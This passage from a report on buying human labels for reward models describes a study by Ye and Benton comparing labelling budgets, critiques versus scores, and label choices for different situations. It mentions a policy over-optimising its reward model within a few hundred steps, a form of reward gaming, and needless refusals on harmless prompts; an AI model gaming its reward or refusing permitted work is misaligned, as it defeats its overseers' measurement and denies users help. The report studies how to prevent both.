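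| Given rubrics based on the expert's critiques | none | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned, small budget | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, large budget | 20,000 for stories or 6,000 for plans, then half as many per round | 100% | 100% |

Each rubric took only about ten graded outputs to write, but the whole story run used about 3,000 grades. Most of these went on choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. After every 50 training steps, the researchers collected 100 expert grades to see whether quality had started to fall. They considered this worthwhile because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

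In the story experiments, the expert's written critiques mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only on scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, even with as much data as the large budget allowed. One trained only on critiques did as well as one trained on both. A human expert who has spent ten minutes reading an answer should therefore also write down what is wrong with it.

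Another test gives more direct evidence for labelling the current policy's outputs. Ye and Benton restarted the story policy from scratch with reward models saved after different rounds. Training with the second- or third-round model recovered the full gain, but training with the first-round model, which was trained only on the starting policy's stories, did not. All the models agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the starting policy's, but the later models agreed better on stories from further into training. The later models were also trained on more grades in total, so the newer stories may not explain the whole difference.

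Careful selection again added little when Ye and Benton chose examples for the reward model's prompt. Picking those with the most variable grades, or those on which the reward model and the expert disagreed most, worked no better than picking at random. A random sample of the current policy's outputs already changes as the policy improves.

The study has one or two runs per method and no human experts. A fixed budget also has to cover a first batch large enough to be useful, because in the story experiments, fine-tuning on only a few grades at first made the reward model agree less with the expert.

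### Matching labels to the situation

The table combines these results with those on weak policies, heavy selection and severe harms. "Experiments" means that researchers trained models with such labels and compared the results with an alternative, although a language model often provided the labels instead of people. "Inference" means that the advice follows from calculations or from experiments on a related question.

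| Situation | Labels worth buying | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weak learner that sometimes succeeds | Quick good-or-bad ratings, then pairs of a good output and a clearly worse one | Experiments for wide gaps; inference for rating first |
| Strong learner | Labels on random recent outputs, with written critiques and the strength of each preference | Experiments |
| Heavy selection, such as best-of-N with a large N | Good-or-bad verdicts on the highest-scoring outputs | Inference, with support from experiments in mathematics |
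| Severe harms | Severity grades for failures, a deliberate search for rare ones, and harmless look-alikes to prevent needless refusals | Mostly inference; experiments support ranking answers by harm |
| No correct answers available | Comparisons between poor outputs that differ clearly, with second opinions on doubtful pairs | Small experiments for wide gaps; inference for second opinions |
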